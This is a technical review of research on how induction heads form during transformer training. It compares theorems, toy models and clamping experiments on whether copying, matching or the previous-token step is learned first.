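When all the matrices trained together, including the feed-forward layer, the model learned the ordinary bigrams faster than the induction head. Recall for the output matrix also improved early, but this helped the model predict successors only a little. Most of the improvement in predicting successors came later, a delay the researchers attribute to the key matrices. The recall scores behaved similarly in a fuller model with trained embeddings, a nonlinear MLP and normalisation layers. The joint-training results therefore support fairly well the claim that copying comes early, but the claim that matching comes before the previous-token step rests mostly on the freezing experiment and the theorem.

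The choice of triggers affects the steps differently. Using fewer triggers, or only rare ones, slows down the induction head, and the recall scores suggest that the delay is in copying, because the data contains fewer successors to learn from. Drawing new triggers for each sequence also slows it down, but this delay seems to come from the key matrices, since the matching matrix has to store many more possible triggers. Fixed triggers are faster to learn, but the head then responds only to the triggers from training, whereas a head trained with random triggers responds to any repeated character.

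The distribution of successors also matters. When the researchers drew successors from the ordinary bigram statistics instead of uniformly, the copying and matching memories ended up weaker, and the model did worse on unusual successors. They attribute this to the feed-forward layer, which already predicts many of the common successors and so leaves less error for the induction circuit to correct. Recall for the previous-token matrix hardly changed.

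That matrix learns early positions much faster than late ones. The first occurrence of a trigger usually comes early in a sequence, and the gradient in the theorem also shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, trace this imbalance to how the model represents positions. With a separate vector for every position, the model has to learn 255 links from a position to its predecessor, and in their experiment it failed to learn most of those beyond position 128. With relative positions, "one back" is the same relation everywhere, and the model stored over 90 percent of the associations it needed.

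The previous-token step may therefore be slow partly because the model uses absolute positions. Wang and Sato don't test whether relative positions would change the order, because their proof takes the three gradient steps in the same sequence.

### From thousands of weights to three

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, all the parts train at once, so the order in which they form comes from training rather than being assumed. The model sees $N$ item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. All the vectors are new in each example, so memorising pairs doesn't help. Each label's position vector is a fixed rearrangement of its item's position vector, so the model can match each label to its item. This matching is the previous-token step in this task.

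The model has two attention layers, no MLPs and $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the item vectors. The researchers prove that if all the weights start at zero, training can change them in only 19 independent ways. Rotating all the items and labels in the same way leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. Throughout training, each block of the weight matrices must therefore be zero, a multiple of the identity, or (for positions) a combination of the identity and the fixed rearrangement.

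After training, only three of the 19 numbers were large: $\gamma$ for copying, $\beta$ for matching and $\alpha$ for the previous-token step. A model trained with just these three had almost the same loss curve, except that the drop came slightly sooner, so the other 16 don't help the induction head to form.

The main theorem concerns this three-parameter model. It counts a parameter as having emerged when it first reaches 1/2, and gives

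$$T_\gamma < T_\beta < T_\alpha,\qquad T_\gamma=\Theta(N),\quad T_\beta=\Theta(N^2),\quad T_\alpha=\Theta(N^2)$$

where $\Theta(N^2)$ means that the time grows in proportion to $N^2$ once $N$ is large. Doubling the number of pairs roughly doubles the time for copying and quadruples the time for the other two.

### An example with four pairs

With $N=4$, the context might be "cat red dog blue fox green owl grey", followed by the query "owl". The right answer is "grey". As in the theorem, each word's vector has length one and is perpendicular to all the others, and the query comes from the last pair.

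At first, the query spreads its attention evenly over the eight words, so the second layer retrieves one-eighth of each, including "grey". Outputting this mixture is slightly better than outputting nothing, so the squared error falls from 1 to 0.875 as $\gamma$ grows from 0 to 1. The initial gradient on $\gamma$ is $1/N$, or 0.25 here, and it shrinks with more pairs because the right label makes up less of the mixture.

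The first layer is also untrained, so "grey" averages over the seven words before it (in this model, a position can't attend to itself). One of them is "owl", so the tag on "grey" is one-seventh "owl". No other word in the context has any "owl" in its tag, because no other word comes after "owl". Raising $\beta$ makes the query attend more to "grey". Once $\gamma$ is about 1, the gradient on $\beta$ is $1/(2N^2)$, or about 0.03. $N$ is squared because "owl" is only a small part of the tag and "grey" gets only a small part of the attention.

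The causal mask is essential here because it stops each position from attending to later ones. Without it, uniform attention would give every position the same average, leaving nothing to match.

The previous-token parameter can't start in the same way. Raising $\alpha$ puts more "owl" into the tag on "grey", but this has no effect on the output unless the second layer already uses the tags. The paper's equations make the dependence explicit:

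$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=\beta\cdot\frac{2N-2}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\cdot\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

When $\beta$ is zero, $\alpha$ doesn't move at all. Matching has no such problem, because the tag contains some "owl" even when $\alpha$ is zero. This asymmetry is the reason for the order. Integrating the equation from the start of training gives

$$\alpha+\frac{e^{\alpha}-1}{2N-2}=\frac{\beta^2}{2}$$

so with four pairs $\alpha$ is only 0.11 when $\beta$ reaches 0.5, and $\beta$ has to reach 1.10 before $\alpha$ gets to 0.5.

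Solving the full set of equations numerically for four pairs gives approximately the following, with time in the units of the equations:

| Event | Time | Attention from "grey" to "owl" | Attention from the query to "grey" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Copying parameter reaches 1/2 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Matching parameter reaches 1/2 | 19 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
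| Previous-token parameter reaches 1/2 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| "Grey" gives half its attention to "owl" | 42 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Query gives half its attention to "grey" | 45 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

For large $N$, the same equations predict that copying emerges at about $0.7N$, matching at $0.96N^2$ and the previous-token step ($\alpha$) at $1.7N^2$. Copying's lead therefore grows with the context length, while the previous-token step always takes about 1.8 times as long as matching. After matching emerges, the wait for $\alpha$ is more than three-quarters as long as the whole time matching took, so it is generous to say, as the paper's discussion does, that $\alpha$ emerges quickly once the other two are in place.

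The paper's simulations agree with the predicted order and the quadratic growth, but how far apart the last two steps appear in the plot depends on the threshold. The researchers lowered the threshold for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 to make the separation easier to see. According to the equations, the previous-token step then takes about 4.3 times as long as matching when $N$ is large. The absolute gap is about $0.7N^2$ at both thresholds, so the ratio is larger at 0.1 because matching reaches that threshold much earlier.

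### The same run has a different order in its attention patterns

All three parameters have emerged by time 32, when the loss is still 0.81 and both layers attend only slightly more to the right place than they did at the start. By the paper's definition, in-context learning is present at this point, but most of the improvement comes between times 32 and 45.

The order also changes if attention is the measure. Attention from "grey" to "owl" reaches 0.5 at time 42, and attention from the query to "grey" reaches 0.5 at time 45. A researcher who used an attention score of 0.5 as the threshold would report that the previous-token head formed first, although the previous-token parameter provably emerges last in the same run. The equations imply this reversal for any $N$ of two or more. With 16 pairs, attention from the query to the right label is only 0.12 when attention from that label to its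 item reaches 0.5.

This happens because the query's attention depends on the product of $\beta$ and the share of "owl" in the tag. Matching has to start early for gradient descent to learn the previous-token step, but it can't produce sharp attention until "owl" makes up a large share of the tag.

The theorem and the checkpoint studies therefore don't contradict each other. Hoogland and colleagues saw previous-token attention rise before prefix matching in their two-layer language model, but a circuit that learned its weights in the reverse order could show the same sequence. That order is also compatible with the nearly simultaneous rise in attention scores that Gonon and colleagues found, since the two crossings in the example are only three time units apart after a wait of more than 40. To tell whether a language model follows the theorem's order, researchers would have to look for matching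 weights that appear while the previous-token pattern is still weak. The early overlap between what the previous-token heads write and what the induction heads read in the two-layer language model is a hint of such weights.

The growth rates in the theorem are also little guide to how abrupt the change is. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out that a sudden transition and a gradual one can both take time proportional to the square of the context length. They studied the previous-token step alone, which they call copying, by training a single attention layer to output the preceding token. With softmax attention, the layer averaged over the whole context until it had roughly 300 training sequences, and then its loss dropped sharply. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the layer first learned to average and then moved gradually towards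 the previous token. Uniform averaging therefore came first even when the layer was trained directly to output the previous token.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Fixing the query to the last pair looks like the most suspicious assumption, because it makes "grey" the only word with any "owl" in its tag. If the query were "fox", the tags on "green", "owl" and "grey" would all contain some of it, with shares of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7. But the initial gradient on $\beta$ depends on how far the right label's share exceeds the average over the eight words, and this excess is smallest for the last pair:

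| Query | Share of the query in its label's tag | Excess over the average |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| dog | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| fox | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| owl | 0.14 | 0.13 |

With a random query, the initial push toward matching would be more than twice as large on average. The assumption simplifies the proof but doesn't create the early signal for matching. The induction head still formed when the researchers trained the model with all 19 parameters on random queries.

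Starting from zero matters more, because it guarantees that no part starts out partly learned and that the initial gradient on $\alpha$ is exactly zero. Small random weights should behave similarly, and the freezing experiment in *Birth of a Transformer* did start from random weights. But a large random initialisation could include a head that already attends more to the previous token, and the order would then no longer follow from the argument.

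Using perpendicular vectors also removes the noise caused by overlap between vectors. With 16 pairs, the last label's tag contains only 1/31 of its item, or about 0.03. Two random vectors in 256 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.06, so the noise in any single example can be larger than the signal. The noise averages out over many examples because the overlap is as often negative as positive, but a real model with related words and limited data may take longer to learn the signal.

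The optimiser could also shrink the gaps. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, in which a gradient ten times smaller means learning ten times more slowly. Language models usually train with Adam or a related method, which rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. A part with a small but consistent gradient can then learn almost as fast as one with a large gradient. Matching and the previous-token step would still depend on copying, but the predicted times of order $N$ and $N^2$ might not hold.

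Part of the order does appear under more realistic conditions. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) analysed how attention-only transformers of any moderate depth, starting from small random weights, change in the first steps of training on natural text. The loss covers every position and all the weights train together. In the leading terms of their formulas, the output matrix grows in proportion to the number of steps, the value matrices in proportion to its square, and the key-query and position weights in proportion to roughly its fourth power. The weights of a transformer trained on natural text closely matched these formulas.

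This supports the claim that a model learns what to output before it learns where to attend. The output matrix begins as a table of bigram statistics, which also fits the early learning of bigrams in *Birth of a Transformer*. But the formulas are the same for every layer, so they don't show whether the second layer learns matching before the first layer learns previous-token attention. Im and colleagues expect the layers to differ only later in training.

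The theorem assumes that the loss counts a single prediction, which only an induction circuit can make well. This assumption limits the theorem's relevance to language models more than any other. The previous-token step has no other use in this task, so its entire training signal must come through the matching step. On ordinary text, the previous-token step also helps predict common three-token sequences, and in proofs for some other tasks, the first layer learns first.

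A previous-token head that formed for such a reason would also change the timing of the other steps. With four pairs, the initial gradient on $\beta$ would be about six times larger if "grey" already gave 90 percent of its attention to "owl". For large $N$, learning to match would then take time proportional to $N$ instead of $N^2$, because the rest of the context would no longer dilute the tag.

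## When is the previous-token step learned first?

Several theoretical papers describe training in which the first attention layer learns to find the preceding token before the second layer learns to match. In three of them, the researchers trained the layers in separate stages, so the order is at least partly a result of the schedule. The more important question is whether the same order would appear if all the parts trained together and, if so, what in the task or the starting weights would produce it.

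### Finding the token that each position depends on

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, use sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, called its parent. The parents' positions are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities of a token given its parent differ between sequences. If the parent is always the preceding token, each sequence is a Markov chain, so the next token's probabilities depend only on the current token. The model then has to find earlier occurrences of the current token and average over the tokens that followed them, a probabilistic version of what an induction head does.

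The proof uses a model with two trainable matrices, one for first-layer attention between positions and one for the matching step. The copying step is fixed in its final form and isn't trained. The first layer starts with uniform attention, while the matching matrix starts at $\beta_0$ times the identity, so each token already matches itself slightly. Training updates the first layer alone, then the matching matrix alone.

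In the first stage, the update to the attention scores from position $i$ is approximately proportional to

$$\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\,J_i\,g_i$$

where $S$ is the number of different tokens, $T$ is the length of the sequence and $J_i$ is the derivative of the softmax. The entry $g_{i,j}$ measures how useful it is for position $i$ to attend to position $j$. For the true parent $p(i)$, it equals the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens:

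$$g_{i,p(i)}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{P(s,s')^2}{P(s)P(s')}\right]-1$$

Here $P(s,s')$ is the probability that the parent is $s$ and the token at position $i$ is $s'$, and the expectation is over the chains. The quantity is zero if the two tokens are independent. Any other earlier token is connected to position $i$ only through the parent, so it carries less information about the token there. The parent's score therefore grows fastest, until nearly all of position $i$'s attention is on the parent.

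As an example, take chains with two tokens. Half of the chains repeat the preceding token 90 percent of the time, and the other half switch to the other token 90 percent of the time. The formula gives these values:

| Position attended to | Usefulness $g$ |
|---|---|
| Current token | 0 |
| One back | 0.64 |
| Two back | 0 |
| Three back | 0.41 |

Attending two positions back gives no benefit on average, because it misleads the model in switching chains as much as it helps in repeating ones. Attending three positions back helps in both kinds of chain, but less reliably than attending one position back.

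If the factor $\beta_0$ were zero, the first layer would get no training signal, just as the previous-token parameter in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* can't change until matching has begun. Nichani and colleagues therefore prove that gradient descent finds the right parent once some matching exists, but not that the first layer would learn first if both layers were free to change.

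A small amount of initial matching would probably not be enough for the previous-token step to be learned first. In the four-pair example from the previous section, where everything trains together, the previous-token parameter initially grows $6\beta/7$ times as fast as the matching parameter $\beta$. If $\beta$ starts at 0.1, the previous-token parameter grows more than ten times slower at first. It grows faster from the start only if $\beta$ begins above $7/6$. That example uses a different task, but its first layer depends on the second in the same way.

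Nichani and colleagues also trained full two-layer models without fixing any weights in advance. These models learned the predicted structure for a variety of parent patterns. This is good evidence about the final circuit, but the plots only show the weights after training, so they don't show which layer changed first.

### Several parents and a biased start

In *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024), each token can depend on several earlier ones. The first attention layer has one head for each position in a short window, and a feed-forward layer selects which of the copied tokens to compare. A single number $a$ sets the strength of matching in the second attention layer. The researchers train the feed-forward layer first, then the first attention layer, and finally $a$.

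The previous-token step has a large head start here, because the first-layer stage sharpens a previous-token head that exists before training. The proof assumes that each first-layer head already prefers a different position, since otherwise nothing would make identical heads specialise. In the experiment, each head's score starts at 3 for its preferred position and 0.01 for the other two, so after softmax the preferred position initially gets about 91 percent of the attention.

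Chen and colleagues argue that the stages should also arise in this order without separate training, because the three parts converge at very different rates. The error in selecting parents shrinks exponentially, the error in first-layer attention shrinks polynomially, and $a$ eventually grows only logarithmically. But these rates describe how each part approaches its final value, so the slowest part to converge could still begin learning early.

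The formulas in the paper suggest that matching starts to develop early. The feed-forward layer and the first attention layer both learn at a rate proportional to $a$, so a small $a$ slows them down, but the growth rate of $a$ itself doesn't have this factor. If everything trained together, $a$ would probably begin to grow immediately and speed up the other two. This is consistent with the lengths of the experimental stages, as the researchers trained the first attention layer for 50,000 epochs with $a$ held at 0.01, but trained $a$ for only 5,000.

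They did train all the parts together in another experiment, in which each token depended on the two before it. The feed-forward layer initially favoured the wrong pair, the tokens two and three back. It later switched to the correct pair and the loss dropped sharply, but that pair's share of the selection levelled off at about 0.6 instead of approaching 1. The heads again ended up attending to the right positions. The paper shows first-layer attention only before and after this run, so we can't tell from it whether the heads sharpened before $a$ grew.

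### Why attention to position can be quicker to learn

*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason that doesn't depend on the schedule for why a previous-token head might come first. The paper's model takes a sequence of random numbers and has to output both the number two places before the current one and the result an induction head would give. A parameter $\alpha^*$ sets how much more weight the first target gets than the second.

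The first layer has a single trainable number $p$, which penalises distance. Its attention to the token $z$ places back is proportional to

$$e^{-p(z-1)}$$

and it can't attend to the current token. At $p=0$ attention is uniform. In a long sequence, the preceding token gets 63 percent of the attention at $p=1$ and 95 percent at $p=3$, so increasing one number is enough to build a previous-token head.

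The researchers train this number alone and prove that it grows without limit. They then train the second layer, so the training procedure again fixes the order in which the layers learn. In the paper's equations, the matching step reads each preceding token without going through the first layer, so the first layer gets no training signal from induction. It learns only because looking back one place, twice in a row, finds the number two places back.

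The second stage of training shows a difference between attention based on position and attention based on content. Matching depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight, so, as in the toy loss of Singh and colleagues, both stay tiny for a long time if they start near zero. The positional parameter appears on its own and can grow at a normal speed from the start. As a result, the model learns most of the two-back target quickly, while the induction target stays on a plateau for a time of order

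$$\frac{(1+\alpha^*)^2\,L\,\log(1/\sigma)}{(w^*)^2}$$

where $L$ is the sequence length, $\sigma$ is the initial size of the weights and $w^*$ sets how selectively the target induction head matches. Doubling the sequence length doubles the plateau, as does reducing the initial weights from 0.01 to 0.0001. Raising $\alpha^*$ from 1 to 3 makes it four times as long. The two-back target doesn't interfere with induction here, because separate heads learn the two targets independently. A larger $\alpha^*$ slows induction down by making the induction target a smaller part of the loss.

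This argument depends on how the model represents positions. Wang and colleagues add a positional term directly to the attention scores. If a model instead passes position vectors through its query and key matrices, attention to position also depends on a product of weights, and much of the advantage should disappear.

They also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer, with the same kind of positional term, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. All the weights trained together from a small initial scale. The positional parameters grew first, while the query and key weights stayed small and then grew rapidly as the loss left its plateau. This is the best evidence in these papers that, on real text, attention to position can come before matching. But they measured the total size of each kind of weight across all layers and heads. A general preference for recent tokens, in either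 layer, would produce the same curves, so the result doesn't show when a previous-token head formed.

The optimiser also affects the delay. In a larger version of the artificial task, a model trained with plain gradient descent learned the two-back target and then stayed on the plateau for the rest of the run. With Adam, the model also learned the two-back target first, but it eventually left the plateau and learned the other target.

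### From single-token counts to pairs

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained both layers together on Markov chains, with new transition probabilities for every sequence. Most of the chains had two or three different tokens, and the sequences were usually 100 tokens long. The researchers compared the model's predictions during training with three strategies:

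- The uniform strategy gives every token the same probability.
- The unigram strategy counts how often each token has appeared in the sequence.
- The bigram strategy counts what has followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

In the sequence "a b a b a b a", the unigram strategy slightly favours "a", which makes up four of the seven tokens, while the bigram strategy strongly favours "b", which has followed "a" every time.

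The transformer moved early from uniform to unigram predictions, stayed there for a long time and then switched quickly to bigram predictions. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages but made the switch at different times. A one-layer model never did much better than the unigram strategy, even with eight times as much training.

A model that copies under uniform attention makes unigram predictions. The first drop in the loss therefore fits the claim in *Birth of a Transformer* that copying forms first. The evidence this time comes from a standard attention-only transformer with all its weights training together.

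Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which copying is fixed. It has one set of weights for how far back the first layer looks and one matrix for matching. Within each, all the weights start equal. The researchers calculated the first two gradient steps for chains of two tokens and a simplified loss.

After one step, the weights that match a token to itself have grown about four times as much as the weights that match it to the other token. The position weights are not yet useful, because they are largest for the current token and fall off smoothly with distance. The weight for the preceding token becomes the largest only after the second step. Matching therefore starts first, even though both layers can change.

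The researchers report the same order in experiments with the simplified model, but say the evidence is less clear in full transformers. This is partly because the second layer's attention pattern also depends on the first layer, as described in the previous section, so it doesn't reliably show when matching was learned.

The full transformers do show one indirect sign of early matching. Shortly before the second drop in the loss, the first layer briefly attends more to positions an odd number of tokens back, as in the two-token example above. In the simplified model, this alternating pattern appears only after the matching matrix has begun to favour identical tokens. Its appearance in a full transformer therefore suggests that some matching developed before the previous-token head became sharp.

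### Does the simpler solution cause the delay?

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the long unigram stage helps or hinders a model in learning bigrams. They trained models on chains in which single-token counts were more or less informative, then tested every model on the original kind of chain. Models learned fastest, with no long plateau, when the counts were useless. The unigram stage is therefore not a prerequisite for the induction head, and the researchers suggest that it delays the head's formation.

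Their calculation offers a mechanism in which the first gradient step on ordinary chains pushes the first layer's attention towards the current token. This push and a still nearly uniform matching matrix together produce unigram predictions. The push disappears when single-token counts carry no information.

However, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the delay caused by the unigram solution, because changing the chains also changes the signal for matching. In the calculation for chains without unigram information, the first step strengthens only the weights that match a token to itself, while on ordinary chains it also somewhat strengthens the wrong matches. Faster learning could come from this cleaner signal as well as from the absence of the unigram solution. A better test would remove the benefit of unigram predictions without changing the data, for example by supplying those predictions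 to the model from the start.

The sequence was similar when each token depended on the two before it. A transformer with three heads per layer went through unigram and bigram stages before it used both preceding tokens.

### When several pairs of heads could form the circuit

With more than two layers, the heads that will form the circuit aren't fixed in advance. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier theory for training one component at a time, because this hides competition between circuits. They prove that, for a broad class of tasks and under certain assumptions about the data and the model, attention and output weights that start within a small set of interpretable directions stay within it throughout training. This lets the researchers follow all the possible circuits at once. A two-layer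 model with one head per layer has 28 such directions.

They applied this to a three-layer model with one head per layer, which can build an induction circuit from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. They varied the initial strength of two matching connections, from layer 1 to layer 2 and from layer 2 to layer 3, and recorded which circuit the model learned.

Whether a circuit wins can depend on the initial strength of connections it doesn't use, as well as its own. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tends to win when the connection between those layers starts strong. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 also benefits from a stronger connection between layers 1 and 2. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need both its own connection and the one between layers 2 and 3 to start strong.

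Musat and colleagues attribute this to the parts that the circuits share. The two circuits that start in layer 1 can use the same previous-token head, so they partly help each other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it needs the same layers for different jobs. When it strengthens, it can hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which makes it easier for the one in layers 1 and 2 to form. The training curves for 12 random seeds appear to support this explanation, though it remains an interpretation of one small model.

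The competition also makes it harder to infer the order of the steps from the order in which the layers change. The head in layer 2 can become either the previous-token head or the induction head, so if layer 2 changes before layer 1, it could be learning either step. Researchers first have to identify what each head is learning.

### Comparing the set-ups

The table includes the two papers from the previous section for comparison. "Together" means that all the trainable parts learn at the same time.

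| Study | Task | Starting point | Training | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | Chains with one parent per token | Uniform first layer, weak matching, fixed copying | First layer, then matching | Previous-token step first, by design |
| Chen and colleagues | Chains with several parents | First-layer heads already biased, weak matching | Feed-forward layer, first attention layer, then matching | Previous-token step before matching, by design |
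| Wang and colleagues, artificial task | Number two back, plus induction | Small equal weights | First layer, then second | Previous-token step first, by design |
| Wang and colleagues, WikiText-2 | Ordinary text | Small weights | Together | Positional weights before query and key weights |
| Edelman and colleagues, simplified model | Markov chains | Equal weights, fixed copying | Together | Matching, then previous-token step |
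| Edelman and colleagues, transformer | Markov chains | Standard transformer | Together | Unigram copying first, the rest unclear |
| *Birth of a Transformer* | Triggers with changing successors | Random weights | Together, or with some parts frozen | Copying first, then probably matching |
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | New item-label pairs | All weights zero | Together | Copying, matching, previous-token step |

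None of the studies that train all parts of the model together shows the previous-token step starting first on a task where only induction uses it. The WikiText-2 run comes closest to the textbook order, but it trains on ordinary text, where attending to recent tokens is useful even without an induction head.

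## What happens when one part of the circuit is supplied in advance?

If the previous-token step starts late on tasks where only induction uses it, supplying a previous-token head in advance might speed up learning of the rest of the circuit, or it might make little difference. Singh and colleagues tested this by clamping, or fixing chosen activations at given values throughout training so that the model only has to learn the remaining parts. They took the idea from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of individual neurons.

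The freezing experiment in *Birth of a Transformer* showed which parts of the circuit can't learn while another is missing. Clamping supplies one part in advance, which shows how much of the delay in forming an induction head comes from waiting for that part.

### The task and its plateau

The model sees two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. It has to output that character's label, so the right answer to "A 0 B 1 A" is "0". The characters come from Omniglot, a standard dataset, and a fixed image network turns each one into a vector. The main experiments use 50 character classes, with one image each, and 5 labels. The labels change from sequence to sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. The transformer has two attention layers of eight heads and no MLPs, and the loss counts only the final label.

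Accuracy soon rises from 20 percent, which is chance with five labels, to about 50 percent. At this point the model gives equal probability to the two labels in the context, and the loss stays near $\log 2$, or 0.69. The phase change follows, after which accuracy reaches 99.99 percent. The trained model also handles characters it never saw in training and pairs of labels it never saw together.

The model therefore does some crude copying before the phase change begins. Some of this copying may use heads that later do a different job. When Singh and colleagues cut the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output at successive checkpoints, the loss rose before the phase change but hardly at all by the end.

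### Five steps and three subcircuits

Singh and colleagues divide the circuit into five computations, which their experiments then group into three subcircuits:

| Computation | What happens on "A 0 B 1 A" | Subcircuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to the previous token | "0" attends to the first "A" | First layer |
| Writing the previous token | The head writes "A" into the position of "0" as a tag | First layer |
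| Routing | The second-layer head learns where to read its query, key and value | Matching (query and key), copying (value) |
| Comparing | The query "A" matches the tag on "0" | Matching |
| Output | The attended "0" raises the logit of "0" | Copying |

For the clamping experiments, they left only one second-layer head switched on, because a model with a single such head still goes through a phase change. These are the results:

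| What the researchers supplied | What the model had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| Previous-token attention | Writing the tag, matching, copying | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole first layer | Matching, copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
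| Copying | First layer, matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |

The paper's text calls the units iterations, but its appendix indicates that they are training sequences, which the model processes in batches of 32. If so, the drop in the ordinary run would take about 6,250 updates.

### What the clamps imply about prerequisites

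To supply previous-token attention, the researchers forced one first-layer head to put all its attention on the preceding token. This barely changed the plateau, so although the finished circuit needs previous-token attention, its absence is not the main reason the circuit takes so long to form in this task.

The short context may be part of the explanation. If first-layer attention is uniform, "A" makes up half of the tag on "0" and a quarter of the tag on "1". The matching step can already use this difference of 0.25, although perfect previous-token attention would make it 1. With eight pairs and a query from the last pair, the difference would be only 1/16. Supplying previous-token attention could therefore help much more in a longer context, but the experiment did not test this.

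Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token made learning much slower. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying, and their knock-outs support this. They removed groups of first-layer heads from the finished model while restoring either the second layer's attention patterns or its values:

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention patterns restored | Accuracy with values restored |
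|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads matter almost entirely for where the second layer attends, while the other five heads matter for what it copies. The "first layer" and "copying" subcircuits are therefore less separate in this model than their names suggest.

Supplying the whole first layer had a much larger effect. Under this clamp, the second layer computes its attention as if the sequence were "A A 0 B A", with each position before the query holding the token before it, but takes its values from the original sequence. The drop became less than half as long, but a plateau remained. So even a model with perfect previous-token information doesn't learn the induction head smoothly, because learning to match and learning to copy still depend on each other.

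This clamp supplies more than a previous-token head would. In an ordinary model, the tag and the token share one residual stream, and the second layer has to separate them. The clamp keeps them separate, so some of the speed-up may come from the second layer being able to read them more easily.

Another experiment shows that reading the tag is an obstacle. Singh and colleagues took the first layers of trained models and trained a new second layer on top of each. The new layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random initialization than when they came from different ones. A previous-token head can write its tag along many directions, and the second layer must learn to read from the one that the head uses. This is why the researchers clamped activations rather than weights in their main experiments.

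When matching was supplied, the second-layer head always attended to the right label and copying improved smoothly from the start. Only a lack of useful attention had been delaying it. When the researchers fixed a head to give 70 percent of its attention to the right label and 30 percent to the wrong one, the model could still learn to copy. Learning slowed as the split approached 50–50, where the ordinary phase change returned. A head fixed entirely on the wrong label also produced a smooth curve, because the model learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one.

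To supply copying, the researchers used the head's attention scores for the two labels as output logits and ruled out the other three labels. The plateau became short but did not vanish, because the first layer and matching still depended on each other. This supports the conclusion from the freezing experiment that learning the attention steps requires copying. However, the clamp also starts the model at 50 percent accuracy, so the model can skip the stage in which it learns to choose among the labels in the context.

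### Why a product of three small numbers learns slowly

Singh and colleagues' toy loss, introduced earlier, reproduces this pattern. It is easiest to follow if each vector is a single number with a target of 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2,\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=(1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the product is 0.001 and $a$ grows at a rate of only 0.01. Fixing $c$ at 1 raises the rate to 0.1, and fixing both $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises it to 0.9. Solving the equations gives these times for the product to reach a given share of its target:

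| Numbers fixed at 1 | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| One | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Two | 0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

With nothing fixed, the product takes four-fifths of the time to reach 10 percent, then covers most of the remaining distance in two units of time. With two numbers fixed, the equation becomes $da/dt = 1-a$, so progress is fastest at the start and there is no plateau.

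The starting values matter much more when several parts have to grow together. Starting from 0.05 instead of 0.1 adds 10 units to the wait when all three numbers are free, 0.7 when two are free and less than 0.1 when only one is. Singh and colleagues prove that the point where all the parts are zero is a saddle, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ in the best direction lowers the loss by order $\varepsilon^3$ with three parts and $\varepsilon^2$ with two. More parts would make the plateau longer.

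The toy model explains the plateau but not the formation order. Its three parts are interchangeable, so fixing any one of them has the same effect, whereas in the transformer the effect depends on which part the researchers supply. The parts are not interchangeable in the theorem in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, because matching can start before the previous-token step does.

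### Why checkpoint measurements can mislead

Researchers more often measure a part of the circuit at successive checkpoints of an ordinary training run. Singh and colleagues argue that such progress measures are correlational, even when researchers knock out a part at each checkpoint, because they don't show whether one part's development affects another's.

In the toy model, when nothing is fixed, $a$ takes 8.1 units to reach 0.5 and only another 1.4 to reach 0.9. When $a$ is the only part left to learn, it reaches 0.5 in 0.6 units. A researcher who plotted $a$ only from the first run would see a sudden change and might wrongly conclude that $a$ is intrinsically hard to learn.

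The same thing happened in the transformer. At each checkpoint of an ordinary run, Singh and colleagues replaced the induction head's attention with the perfect pattern and computed the loss to measure how well the model could copy by then. This loss fell suddenly, although the model learns copying smoothly when it has the perfect pattern throughout training. The drop was sudden because the other parts of the circuit gave copying little to learn from until they improved.

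Progress measures are still useful for finding when each part of the circuit forms in ordinary training. Clamping can't be used for this because it changes the course of training. In the ordinary run, the loss with perfect second-layer attention fell earlier than the loss with only perfect previous-token attention. Copying therefore became usable before the steps between previous-token attention and copying did, which matches the theorem's order.

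### Several heads for each job

After training, several second-layer heads act as induction heads. Removing the strongest, head 3, lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other one makes almost no difference. Head 3 alone reaches 98 percent accuracy, and so do the other seven together. Removing one head can therefore make a function seem unnecessary to the model when another head has taken it over.

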